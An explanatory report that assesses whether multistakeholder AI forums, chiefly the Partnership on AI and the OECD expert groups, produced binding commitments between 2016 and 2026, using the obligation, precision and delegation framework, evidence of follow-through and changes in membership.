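# Have multistakeholder AI bodies produced binding commitments? The record from 2016 to 2026

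## What counts as a binding commitment, and how to judge a forum's record

Since 2016, companies that develop artificial intelligence have met with governments, researchers and campaign groups in forums to agree on how to build and use the technology. Large technology companies set up one of the first, the non-profit Partnership on AI, in 2016. Others formed within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, or around the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. These forums have published many principles, codes of conduct and pledges, but much less of their output is law.

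There are two rival readings of that record. One is that multistakeholder forums prepare the way for law by working out norms and vocabulary that legislators later adopt. The other is that they mainly give companies legitimacy (acceptance by the public or governments that companies have a right to decide) and so delay the law. A list of signatures is consistent with both readings, so choosing between them requires a definition of "binding" that distinguishes binding commitments from other commitments, and a way to compare forums.

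### Who sits in a multistakeholder body

A multistakeholder body is a forum in which companies work with at least one other kind of party, such as governments, researchers or civil society groups, to agree norms or practices. An industry association, such as the Frontier Model Forum, has only companies as members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and its only other members at the end of 2024 were Amazon and Meta, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). At a treaty conference, companies and campaigners may lobby and sometimes speak, but states adopt the text and take on the duties in it.

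Many arrangements fall somewhere between. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) distinguishes an "ancillary" format, in which an intergovernmental organisation brings outsiders into its own rule-making, from an "executive" one, in which the mixed group itself runs the regulation. In internet policy, the name "multistakeholder" covers very different bodies. ICANN, the corporation that administers domain names, takes decisions with immediate practical effect, while the Internet Governance Forum, which first met in Athens in 2006, is a place for discussion. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, objected that the label is too crude, since processes that are not very open have adopted it too. When judging a forum, it is therefore more useful to know who could have blocked the text than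 who attended.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The standard tool for grading commitments comes from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places every rule on three scales.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that they must answer for their conduct under the procedures of law and cannot drop the rule when their preferences change. Precision is the degree to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have given someone else the authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and possibly to make further rules. The scales vary independently, and real agreements occupy most of the combinations. These are some of the examples that Abbott and colleagues give:

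| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
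| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

An arrangement can move up the table. The 1985 ozone convention was binding but mostly urged states to act, and its 1987 protocol added detailed rules. Such a move isn't automatic. The level of legalization stayed roughly constant in the regulation of whaling, and it seems to have fallen when the world went from fixed to floating exchange rates.

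Precision is the scale that causes the most confusion. A vague rule can work well if there is a court to interpret it. The European competition rules were loosely worded, and judges and regulators worked out the details over the years. Where there is no court, as is normally the case for a company that has signed an AI pledge, each party interprets the vague rule for itself. A precise rule can also be lenient. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below normal. A speed limit of 55 would constrain them less than the vague instruction does. Similarly, a company that sets itself an exact risk threshold may have set it at a level that will never constrain what it does.

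Under this scheme a treaty can count as highly legalized even if nobody can punish a breach, because almost no international institution would pass a test of enforcement. Companies operate under national courts, where enforcement is routine, so a stricter definition is appropriate for them. A binding commitment is a promise whose breach has a legal consequence that someone has the power to impose. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal consequence for breach. Soft law is the wider family of principles, codes and recommendations that guide conduct without legal force, such as the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. The promises that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are explicitly voluntary. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertake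 to act in line with "the following voluntary commitments".

### Rewriting "we will test our models"

Suppose a company announces, "We will test our models." It keeps this promise if one employee runs one test on one model. The promise is too vague for a court or a journalist to hold the company to it.

A company could make the promise specific enough for an outsider to tell which models it covers and when each test is due: "Before we release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, we will test whether it gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon." The number counts the arithmetic steps in training and is a rough way to identify frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. But the promise would still allow the company to release a model after an alarming test result.

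The next version needs a consequence: "If the result is above our danger threshold, we will not release the model until safeguards bring the risk below it." The Seoul promises have this form. In the law firm Freshfields' summary, each company agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Adding "We will publish the method and the result on the day of release" lets other people check.

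These revisions have made the commitment more precise and easier to check, but no more binding. The company could still abandon it without legal penalty, however much detail it added.

For a company's commitment to become binding, someone other than the company has to require it, set a penalty and name an enforcer. California did so in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The act requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which is a document on how the company will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do at set thresholds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue (Public.Law,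 *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

A court could then decide the case without judging how dangerous the model was. The Attorney General would have to show that the framework promised a test before release, that the company released the model on a certain date, and that it had not run the test.

The result is a binding commitment, though a fairly mild one. The company still writes the framework and may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For the smallest company the law covers, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". The state may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November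 2026.

### Between a promise and a law

Most AI commitments stop somewhere along this path, and it matters where.

Adding a deadline is the easiest way to improve a commitment. According to the British government's statement at the close of the Seoul summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers would publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France. A missed deadline is hard to dispute, but a developer without one can truthfully say for years that it is working on its framework.

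Public reporting is worth more, provided the promise is clear enough to report on. The pledges the White House obtained from AI companies from 2023 onwards had no monitoring mechanism. To judge them, Wang and colleagues had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three quarters. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledges. It also recommends that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment.

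A promise that a statute refers to is stronger still. The California framework is one example. Another is the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which providers may sign and follow to show that they meet the Act's duties. Those duties apply whether or not a provider signs.

Deception law may make some voluntary pledges enforceable. In 2023 the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce the White House pledges because it can act against companies that break public promises. The agency had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data-transfer programmes. FTC staff later wrote that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the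 commitment was made".

This argument has some merit, but its scope is limited. The staff were writing mostly about customers' data. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, an account of a draft FTC policy of July 2026, describes the legal test as a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is an open question whether skipping a bioweapons test misleads a paying chatbot user, and the precedents that Kelley Drye cites concern privacy and advertising. Such a pledge is best classed as voluntary, with some legal risk.

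### Five questions for every forum

1. Who could decide? This means the people who could change or block the text, which is usually a shorter list than the people in the room.
2. How precise was the promise? A fair test is whether two strangers with the same evidence would agree that a company had kept it.
3. Who checks it? The checker may be the company itself, outsiders who read what it chooses to publish, or an authority that can demand documents.
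4. What follows a breach? The answer may be nothing, or bad publicity, or the loss of membership, or a penalty that a court can impose.
5. What changed that would not have changed anyway?

The fifth and last question has two parts, and a forum can do badly on it after doing well on the first four. Follow-through is what a signatory demonstrably did after making a commitment. Additionality is the part of that conduct that would not have happened without the commitment. The three scales cover neither, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately defined legalization by the features of rules and left the rules' effects for separate study.

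### Why additionality is hard to show

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the difficulty with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have made her district's orchestras play worse. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district without cuts, counts few mistakes in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

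Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties, with little need for punishment. They accepted this finding but not the lesson drawn from it. States choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the treaties required little. The more important measure is "depth", the extent to which an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it.

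Deeper commitments are also harder to enforce. In a simple model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If the agreed cut is 5 percent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to make both sides comply. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies reasonably well to AI companies, since a developer that holds a model back for safety reasons loses ground to a rival that does not.

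There are many signs that the AI commitments covered things companies already did or could easily do. Under the British statement on the Seoul frameworks, developers were to act "unless they have already done so". Kelley Drye acknowledged that some of the White House pledges reflected practices already common among the companies. Even in the California statute, the legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. An enforceable law can change little at companies that already do what it requires.

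Measuring the difference a commitment made requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the state of affairs at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude. They are cruder still for AI, because company practice was changing quickly before anyone signed. Comparing signatories with each other is subject to self-selection bias. Wang and colleagues found that the first companies to sign the White House pledges scored higher than those that signed later, and hypothesized that the early signers' business practices fitted the pledges better. An estimate can also understate a pledge's effect. If a pledge stopped a company from dropping its safety tests under commercial pressure, it worked, but outsiders would see no change.

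Good evidence that a commitment changed a company's behavior is rare. It would show that the company changed course soon after signing, to its own disadvantage, and gave the commitment as its reason. The evidence would be more persuasive if similar companies that had not signed carried on as before.

Changes in membership are easier to observe, and they are informative. An organisation that leaves a forum loses access and some prestige, so its departure may mean that it found the forum useless. But members also leave because the fees are high, because a new government dislikes international bodies, or because they lost an argument about something else. Joining is even harder to interpret, because a company may join intending to change or expecting that it won't have to. A resignation deserves weight when the member explained it at the time and the forum's record supports the explanation.

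## The Partnership on AI: ten years of guidance without obligations

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Google took part with DeepMind, its London AI laboratory. According to the press release, published in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the organisation would advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices. The companies also promised board seats to academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*.

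The companies had commercial reasons too. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that the partnership would help "to improve customer trust and benefit society". Kaufman (2016), in *Tech Behemoths Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it was also meant to address companies' worries about possible government regulation. That fits the view that such forums help to hold off regulation, although it is one line in a news digest, not an admission by a founder. The Partnership denies being a lobby, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a resource for policymakers "when relevant and possible".

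### Who governs and who pays

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*, so neither side can outvote the other. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, as chair that year. The directors who joined in 2024 came from Microsoft, the bank Capital One, the Ford Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two universities, according to the *2024 Annual Report*.

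The balance of the board is weak evidence of who shapes a particular document. The Partnership's staff produce its policy papers, and VentureBeat (2020) reported that the organisation rarely discloses which members contributed to them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company softened a recommendation or a campaign group lost an argument over it.

For-profit partners pay membership dues to the Partnership on AI, and foundations give it grants. The Partnership reported that 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. Its report for 2024 lists 80% from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources, but it lists the same three percentages for that year's expenses. The apparent 27-point drop in the corporate share therefore looks more like the result of a layout mistake than a real change.

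The Partnership does not publish what each company pays. *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, 2020) estimates dues in the low to mid six figures, based on a projected revenue of $8.1 million and 23 for-profit members. An even split would be about $350,000 each. That is a trivial sum for a large technology company, but losing several such members would hurt the Partnership's finances, which gives it a reason to avoid positions that its corporate members would find intolerable. There is no direct evidence that a funder ever changed a text.

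### What a member promises

In 2018, the Partnership on AI said its members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight tenets. In the first, the partners "seek to ensure that AI technologies benefit and empower as many people as possible". In others, they commit to open research, engagement with stakeholders, and a culture of cooperation and trust among AI scientists. The Verge (2018) reported that membership required no legally binding promises.

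The tenets would score low on every scale in the legalization scheme. They impose no legal duty, use loose verbs such as "seek" and "strive", and name nobody to settle disputes.

The Partnership does have rules backed by a sanction, but they cover behavior at its events. Its community guidelines (Partnership on AI, 2019) apply to everyone who attends and let it refuse entry to anyone or remove them, at its sole discretion. It has no equally clear penalty for a company that releases an untested model.

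The Partnership requires more of organisations that support its Synthetic Media Framework, a set of practices for AI-generated images, audio and video. They have to publish a case study on how they applied it. But supporting the framework is optional, and a company could meet the reporting requirement by describing something it already did.

### Baidu and Access Now

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in October 2018 as the first member from China and had left by June 2020. Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told Knight that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to resume its membership in 2021. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal.

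The other explanation is politics. Knight noted that Washington had tightened trade restrictions on leading Chinese AI firms, though not on Baidu, and quoted Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, who said that China and AI "became a hot potato" after Baidu joined. A newsletter item, *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, overstated Knight's article by saying that experts believed the tensions mattered more than the money. In the article, Triolo described the political climate but did not claim to know why Baidu had left.

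Baidu could afford the dues. Its 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion, so a fee of $350,000 would have been about 0.002% of it. But a company that is cutting costs may cancel small expenses it does not value. In that case the official reason would be true, and it would imply that Baidu saw little value in membership. Baidu appears on neither the 2024 nor the 2025 partner list. Whatever its motive, its departure shows how easily a company could leave the Partnership, though it is weak evidence of whether membership changed how Baidu built AI.

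Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, published its letter of resignation from the Partnership in October 2020. Its reasons for leaving bear directly on the Partnership's purpose. When it joined about a year earlier, it said it wanted "to create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for risks to human rights. It called ethical principles a first step that governments had to match with "new, binding safeguards".

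Access Now makes three complaints in its letter. First, civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Second, Access Now "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that it encouraged them to respond to civil society or consult it systematically. Third, the members' views differed so radically that the resulting documents were of no use to an organisation that wanted red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

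This last complaint was probably unavoidable. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, sold facial recognition, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also members, had led or supported campaigns to ban it. The Partnership works by consensus, so it could hardly endorse a ban. Instead, it published an educational resource on the technology and took no position on its use.

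Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time, and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. She said there was already evidence that corporate members had made "incremental choices" because of their involvement. She cited a contest to detect deepfakes, in which companies such as Facebook and Microsoft took part, and work on fairness, accountability and transparency, but declined to name the organisations involved in that work. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

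Lyons's point about time was reasonable in 2020. Her evidence was weak, because entering a research contest does not require a company to change its products, and outsiders could not check the unnamed cases. Amazon and Microsoft had made a much larger change in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, when both announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to police. She did not mention these among the Partnership's effects.

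The Partnership sometimes took sides. In 2020 it published a paper arguing against the use of PATTERN, an algorithm that helped the US Bureau of Prisons decide which prisoners to release early. Opposing a government's tool was presumably easier than opposing a product that two of its funders sold, though two cases are too few to show a general tendency.

### Reading the partner lists

An archived, undated partner list from the Partnership on AI includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the *New York Times*, Samsung and McKinsey, none of which is on the 2025 list. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which VentureBeat named as members in October 2020, are not on the 2025 list either.

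The lists are too unreliable for these absences to be counted as resignations. The archived list omits Google and Facebook, which were founders. The 2024 list omits Meedan, a non-profit that works on online misinformation, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, although both are on the archived and 2025 lists. An organisation may be missing because it resigned, its membership lapsed or someone made an editing mistake. Baidu and Access Now definitely left. The lists establish only that the EFF, the *New York Times*, Samsung, McKinsey, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch are absent, and give no dates or reasons.

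The absence of the EFF, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch is consistent with Access Now's complaint. Axios had treated the arrival of the EFF and other advocacy groups as a sign that AI would run into conflict over privacy and discrimination. But the 2025 list still includes other civil society groups, among them the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI Now Institute, ARTICLE 19 and WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights.

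The Partnership on AI had 128 partners in total in 2024. By July 2026 it had more than 150 in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). In 2025 it announced ten new partners, including the Korea AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models for the South Korean government, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore.

The Partnership's 2025 list includes most of the large American developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) but none of the main Chinese ones. Anthropic, a leading developer of frontier models, is on neither that list nor the archived one.

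### What the guidance changed

The Partnership has published a great deal of guidance, and the fairest test of it is whether any company changed its practices afterwards.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of AI failures. The Partnership was its founding partner, and the database has grown to more than 1,000 reports since its launch in 2020, according to the Partnership's ten-year timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*. Because the database does not depend on developers' goodwill, it is useful to researchers but is poor evidence that developers have changed what they do. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025), a progress report by the Partnership's own staff, classed such databases as user-reported and found "low evidence" of organisations sharing summaries of what their own monitoring had found.

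*Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2021) covered how researchers should publish their work. The timeline's evidence of uptake is that Meta cited the norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. The citation shows that someone at Meta had read the norms, but not that Meta did anything it would not have done without them.

The guidance on data enrichment has a stronger claim to have produced some follow-through. Data enrichment is the labelling and cleaning of training data, often by low-paid contract workers. In 2021 the Partnership recommended ways for companies to source this work responsibly, and Google DeepMind adopted the recommendations in 2022. However, the timeline doesn't show which contracts or wages changed, and the recommendations have not led to much openness. In 2026 the Partnership found that developers had still "not published research on risks related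 to worker abuse and labor sourcing".

The Partnership on AI's most relevant document for safety is its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that can power many different products. The *Guidance* is meant to turn shared safety principles into practical advice for the companies that provide these models. It sets out different practices depending on how capable a model is and how widely the developer releases it.

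For frontier models with a restricted release, one baseline practice in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) is to "conduct model evaluations and experiments to identify new indicators for novel risks". A developer could do this in an afternoon or spend a year on it, and the sentence gives no threshold at which a result should stop a release. The timeline names companies that used the publication norms and the data-enrichment guidance, but none that adopted the deployment guidance.

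The Synthetic Media Framework has the best reporting record. It launched in 2023 with ten supporters, and 18 organisations eventually submitted case studies. Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were among them, and Google, Meedan and Code for Africa followed in the final round. Early studies covered transparency, consent, and harmful and responsible uses. Later ones covered direct disclosure, meaning labels and other signals showing viewers that AI made or altered what they see.

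The organisations wrote these accounts themselves, and some describe work that the framework can't have caused. Meedan's contribution, which appears with Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, reports on a research project with three regional groups in South Asia, who used Meedan's own tool to identify synthetic components in harmful, gendered content. Meedan ends by asking social media platforms to give researchers more data. The study is useful, but it covers what Meedan was doing and what it wants others to do. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad called the framework "beneficial towards collectively working out ways" to address AI's challenges, but her comment doesn't mention any change to a product.

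The reporting requirement did get large companies to describe their practice in public on a common set of questions, which the tenets never did. An independent before-and-after comparison would have made the case studies much better evidence.

### The progress reports of 2025 and 2026

The Partnership has also checked how far developers follow some of its advice. In a 2025 report, Pratt and Tanjaya looked at what happens after a company releases a model, and divided good documentation into four practices: sharing information on how people use the model, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They concluded that developers collected some of this information but generally did not share it.

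They gave several reasons. Without agreed standards, companies engaged in "finger-pointing" over whose job it was to document a harm. A developer may not have the data that an app built on its model generates, and the app's maker may be unable to share it for privacy or competitive reasons. Publishing evidence of harm can also invite lawsuits and bad press. Although the Partnership is built on voluntary practice, its report recommended, among other remedies, that governments explore where rules are needed, and it gave policymakers a crucial role in mandating documentation where companies' incentives conflict with society's interests.

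The follow-up, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, again by Pratt and Tanjaya, came out on 29 April 2026, according to Partnership on AI's *Resource Library*. It reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, broke the four practices into 19 processes, and assessed 13 providers. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the providers as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Seven of the 13 are on the Partnership's 2025 partner list.

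The ratings in Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) measure progress between 2025 and 2026, and separate the "practice leaders" from everyone else:

| Practice | Practice leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or Moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
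| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The Partnership published two versions of these ratings. It rated the rest of the field "Limited" on usage information in one and "Moderate" in the other. In both, the leaders made their best progress on usage, and the rest of the field did worst, or tied for worst, on incidents.

The report found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Developers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Some voluntarily share information about security incidents, and they put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on wider safety concerns. Companies also measure their environmental impact in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare.

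A rating of "Significant" is a judgement about how much a company improved its public documentation, not about whether its model became safer, and a company could earn it from a very low starting point. The published ratings also do not compare partners with non-partners, which would be the obvious first test of whether membership matters. The 2025 report allows only one such comparison, and it is awkward for the Partnership. The report found little evidence of usage reporting by developers that restrict access to their models, and it singled out the reports of Anthropic, which was not a partner, as an early example to build on.

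Independent research is less encouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 since the previous edition, and that the impact of models after release was among the most opaque areas. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators and scored some companies for the first time. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later evaluations. It found that developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and had declined in key areas. Developers often gave such work low priority unless it helped sell a product or a regulation required it.

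These results are consistent with the Partnership's report, since a few leaders can improve at one practice while average disclosure falls. But they make it hard to argue that guidance alone changed the industry's behavior. The finding about regulation also supports the recommendation Pratt and Tanjaya had made to governments.

### The case for the Partnership

The Partnership's defenders can fairly object that its main effect is to bring people together and supply ideas that others strengthen, and that looking for changed conduct at individual companies misses this.

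Their best example is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a technical standard for recording the origin and editing history of a piece of media. According to the Partnership's timeline, conversations between members at its 2019 meeting inspired the coalition. If so, the Partnership contributed to a standard that companies can build into cameras, software and platforms, which goes well beyond a list of principles. However, the word "inspired" does not specify how much the meeting contributed. The companies had their own reasons to want a provenance standard and might have created one without the meeting.

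In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for the US government, cited the Partnership's work in three documents. The Departments of Labor and State, the development agency USAID and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration also cited it. These citations offer some support for the view that voluntary forums prepare the ground for law, but the support is limited because the documents included a playbook, a research agenda and a report on open models, none of which could compel a company to act. The Partnership also contributed to drafting the EU's code of practice, which is backed by a statute.

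On 6 July 2026, in its tenth year, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects to show whether commitments to responsible AI lead to progress. Organisations will enter their actions and results in a Global AI Progress Hub, and an annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess whether those actions work. The chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field had principles but lacked proof.

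The usefulness of the hub, which will open to the public in spring 2027, depends largely on what companies choose to enter. The Partnership invites organisations to contribute, and the early contributors it named were BBC StoryWorks, which had produced a video series with it, and a project of the think tank New America. The announcement does not mention a penalty for a company that stays out or omits its failures. An annual report by people willing to name such companies could still be valuable, particularly if it compared partners with non-partners.

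Finlay has since asked for more than better reporting. She and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the session on safe and trustworthy AI at a UN meeting in Geneva. Their September 2026 article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), calls for common rules under which developers would release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. None of the Partnership's eight tenets requires members to do this.

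## The OECD expert groups: principles, a legal definition and company reports

Governments were waiting for the text of the expert group that the OECD convened in 2018, whereas no government has to respond to a paper by the Partnership on AI. Eight months after the group first met, governments adopted a Recommendation that drew on its text. A definition from that work is now part of EU law. The principles for companies remained voluntary, and since 2025 the OECD has asked developers to report publicly on their own practices.

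### From expert group to Recommendation

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee, where member governments meet, agreed to form an expert group to work out principles for trustworthy AI. The group had more than 50 members from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

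National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the members, according to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) the OECD starts discussing general and policy principles*, a notice from the committee through which trade unions advise the organisation. Two union representatives attended the first meeting. The OECD's list of participants also includes officials from Russia and Singapore, which are not OECD members. USCIB, an American business association, wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the Recommendation. USCIB has an interest in reporting influence to its members, and it did not identify any sentence the companies had added or removed.

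According to the OECD's later summary, the experts scoped the principles, reached a common understanding of what an AI system is and described the stages in its life. The digital policy committee, made up of government delegates, then wrote a draft Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting in March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that all 36 OECD members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

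The experts contributed to the text, but governments decided whether to adopt it. The month after the Recommendation was adopted, G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed AI principles drawn from it.

### What adherents promise

The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. Under the safety principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" and should not pose "unreasonable" risks. In a May 2024 revision, governments added that people should be able, "as appropriate", to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. With terms like "unreasonable" and "as appropriate", two people with the same evidence could easily disagree about whether a developer had complied.

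The OECD could have used a stronger instrument, a Decision, which legally binds every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation, by the OECD's own description, is not legally binding but carries a political commitment and "an expectation that Adherents will do their best". Companies are under even less obligation, because the governments only "call on" them to apply the principles.

The OECD reviews the Recommendation infrequently. Its Council told the digital policy committee to report on implementation after five years, and in 2024 the committee concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained relevant but needed updating (OECD, 2024). The next report is due by 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. The OECD also publishes an index of countries' progress. But the Recommendation gives nobody the authority to rule that a country has failed to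 keep its promise, and a committee of governments reviewing their own commitments has little reason to ask for it.

### The definition that entered EU law

One subgroup of the 2018 experts worked on the question "What is AI", and the Recommendation included a definition from the start. On 8 November 2023 the OECD revised it, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces content. EU legislators were then in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, and they reached agreement in December. Article 3(1) of the Act follows the revised OECD text closely:

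| Element | OECD definition, November 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | Same words |
| Purpose | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same words |
| Mechanism | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same words |
| Examples of outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same words |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same words |
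| Autonomy | A second sentence notes that systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Change after release | The second sentence notes that systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The main difference is where autonomy appears. The OECD mentions it in a separate sentence, as one way AI systems differ. The EU made it part of the test, so a system with no autonomy falls outside the law. Adaptiveness is optional because the EU definition uses the word "may". The EU's phrase about autonomy comes from the OECD's 2019 definition, which described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so the Act combines wording from both OECD versions.

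This is unusually good evidence of influence. Legislators wrote in the Act's recitals that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations, and the OECD says the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition. But the expert group deserves only part of the credit, because a government committee and its working party approved the 2023 wording. The EU also takes part in the OECD's work, so European officials may have helped write the text that their legislators then borrowed.

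Supplying a definition is also a much smaller contribution than supplying a duty, because a definition settles only which systems a law covers, not what anyone must do about them. If a bank uses a model trained on past loans to score new applicants, the model is an AI system under either text because it infers its scores from the data it receives. But the bank doesn't have to do anything about it until a legislator adds a rule, such as an obligation to test the model for bias, and a penalty for ignoring it. A strict law and a lenient one could use the same definition. EU legislators created the EU's obligations and fines, and the Recommendation contains no equivalent.

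That probably made agreement easier. A company that sells in many countries benefits from a single definition even if it would prefer not to be regulated. The wording still matters commercially because a narrower definition would exempt more products, but no company had to change its conduct when the OECD adopted the definition.

### A code of conduct for developers

The G7 group of large advanced economies addressed developers more directly. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan and in October issued an international code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-generated content. Another, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), is for developers to share evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities.

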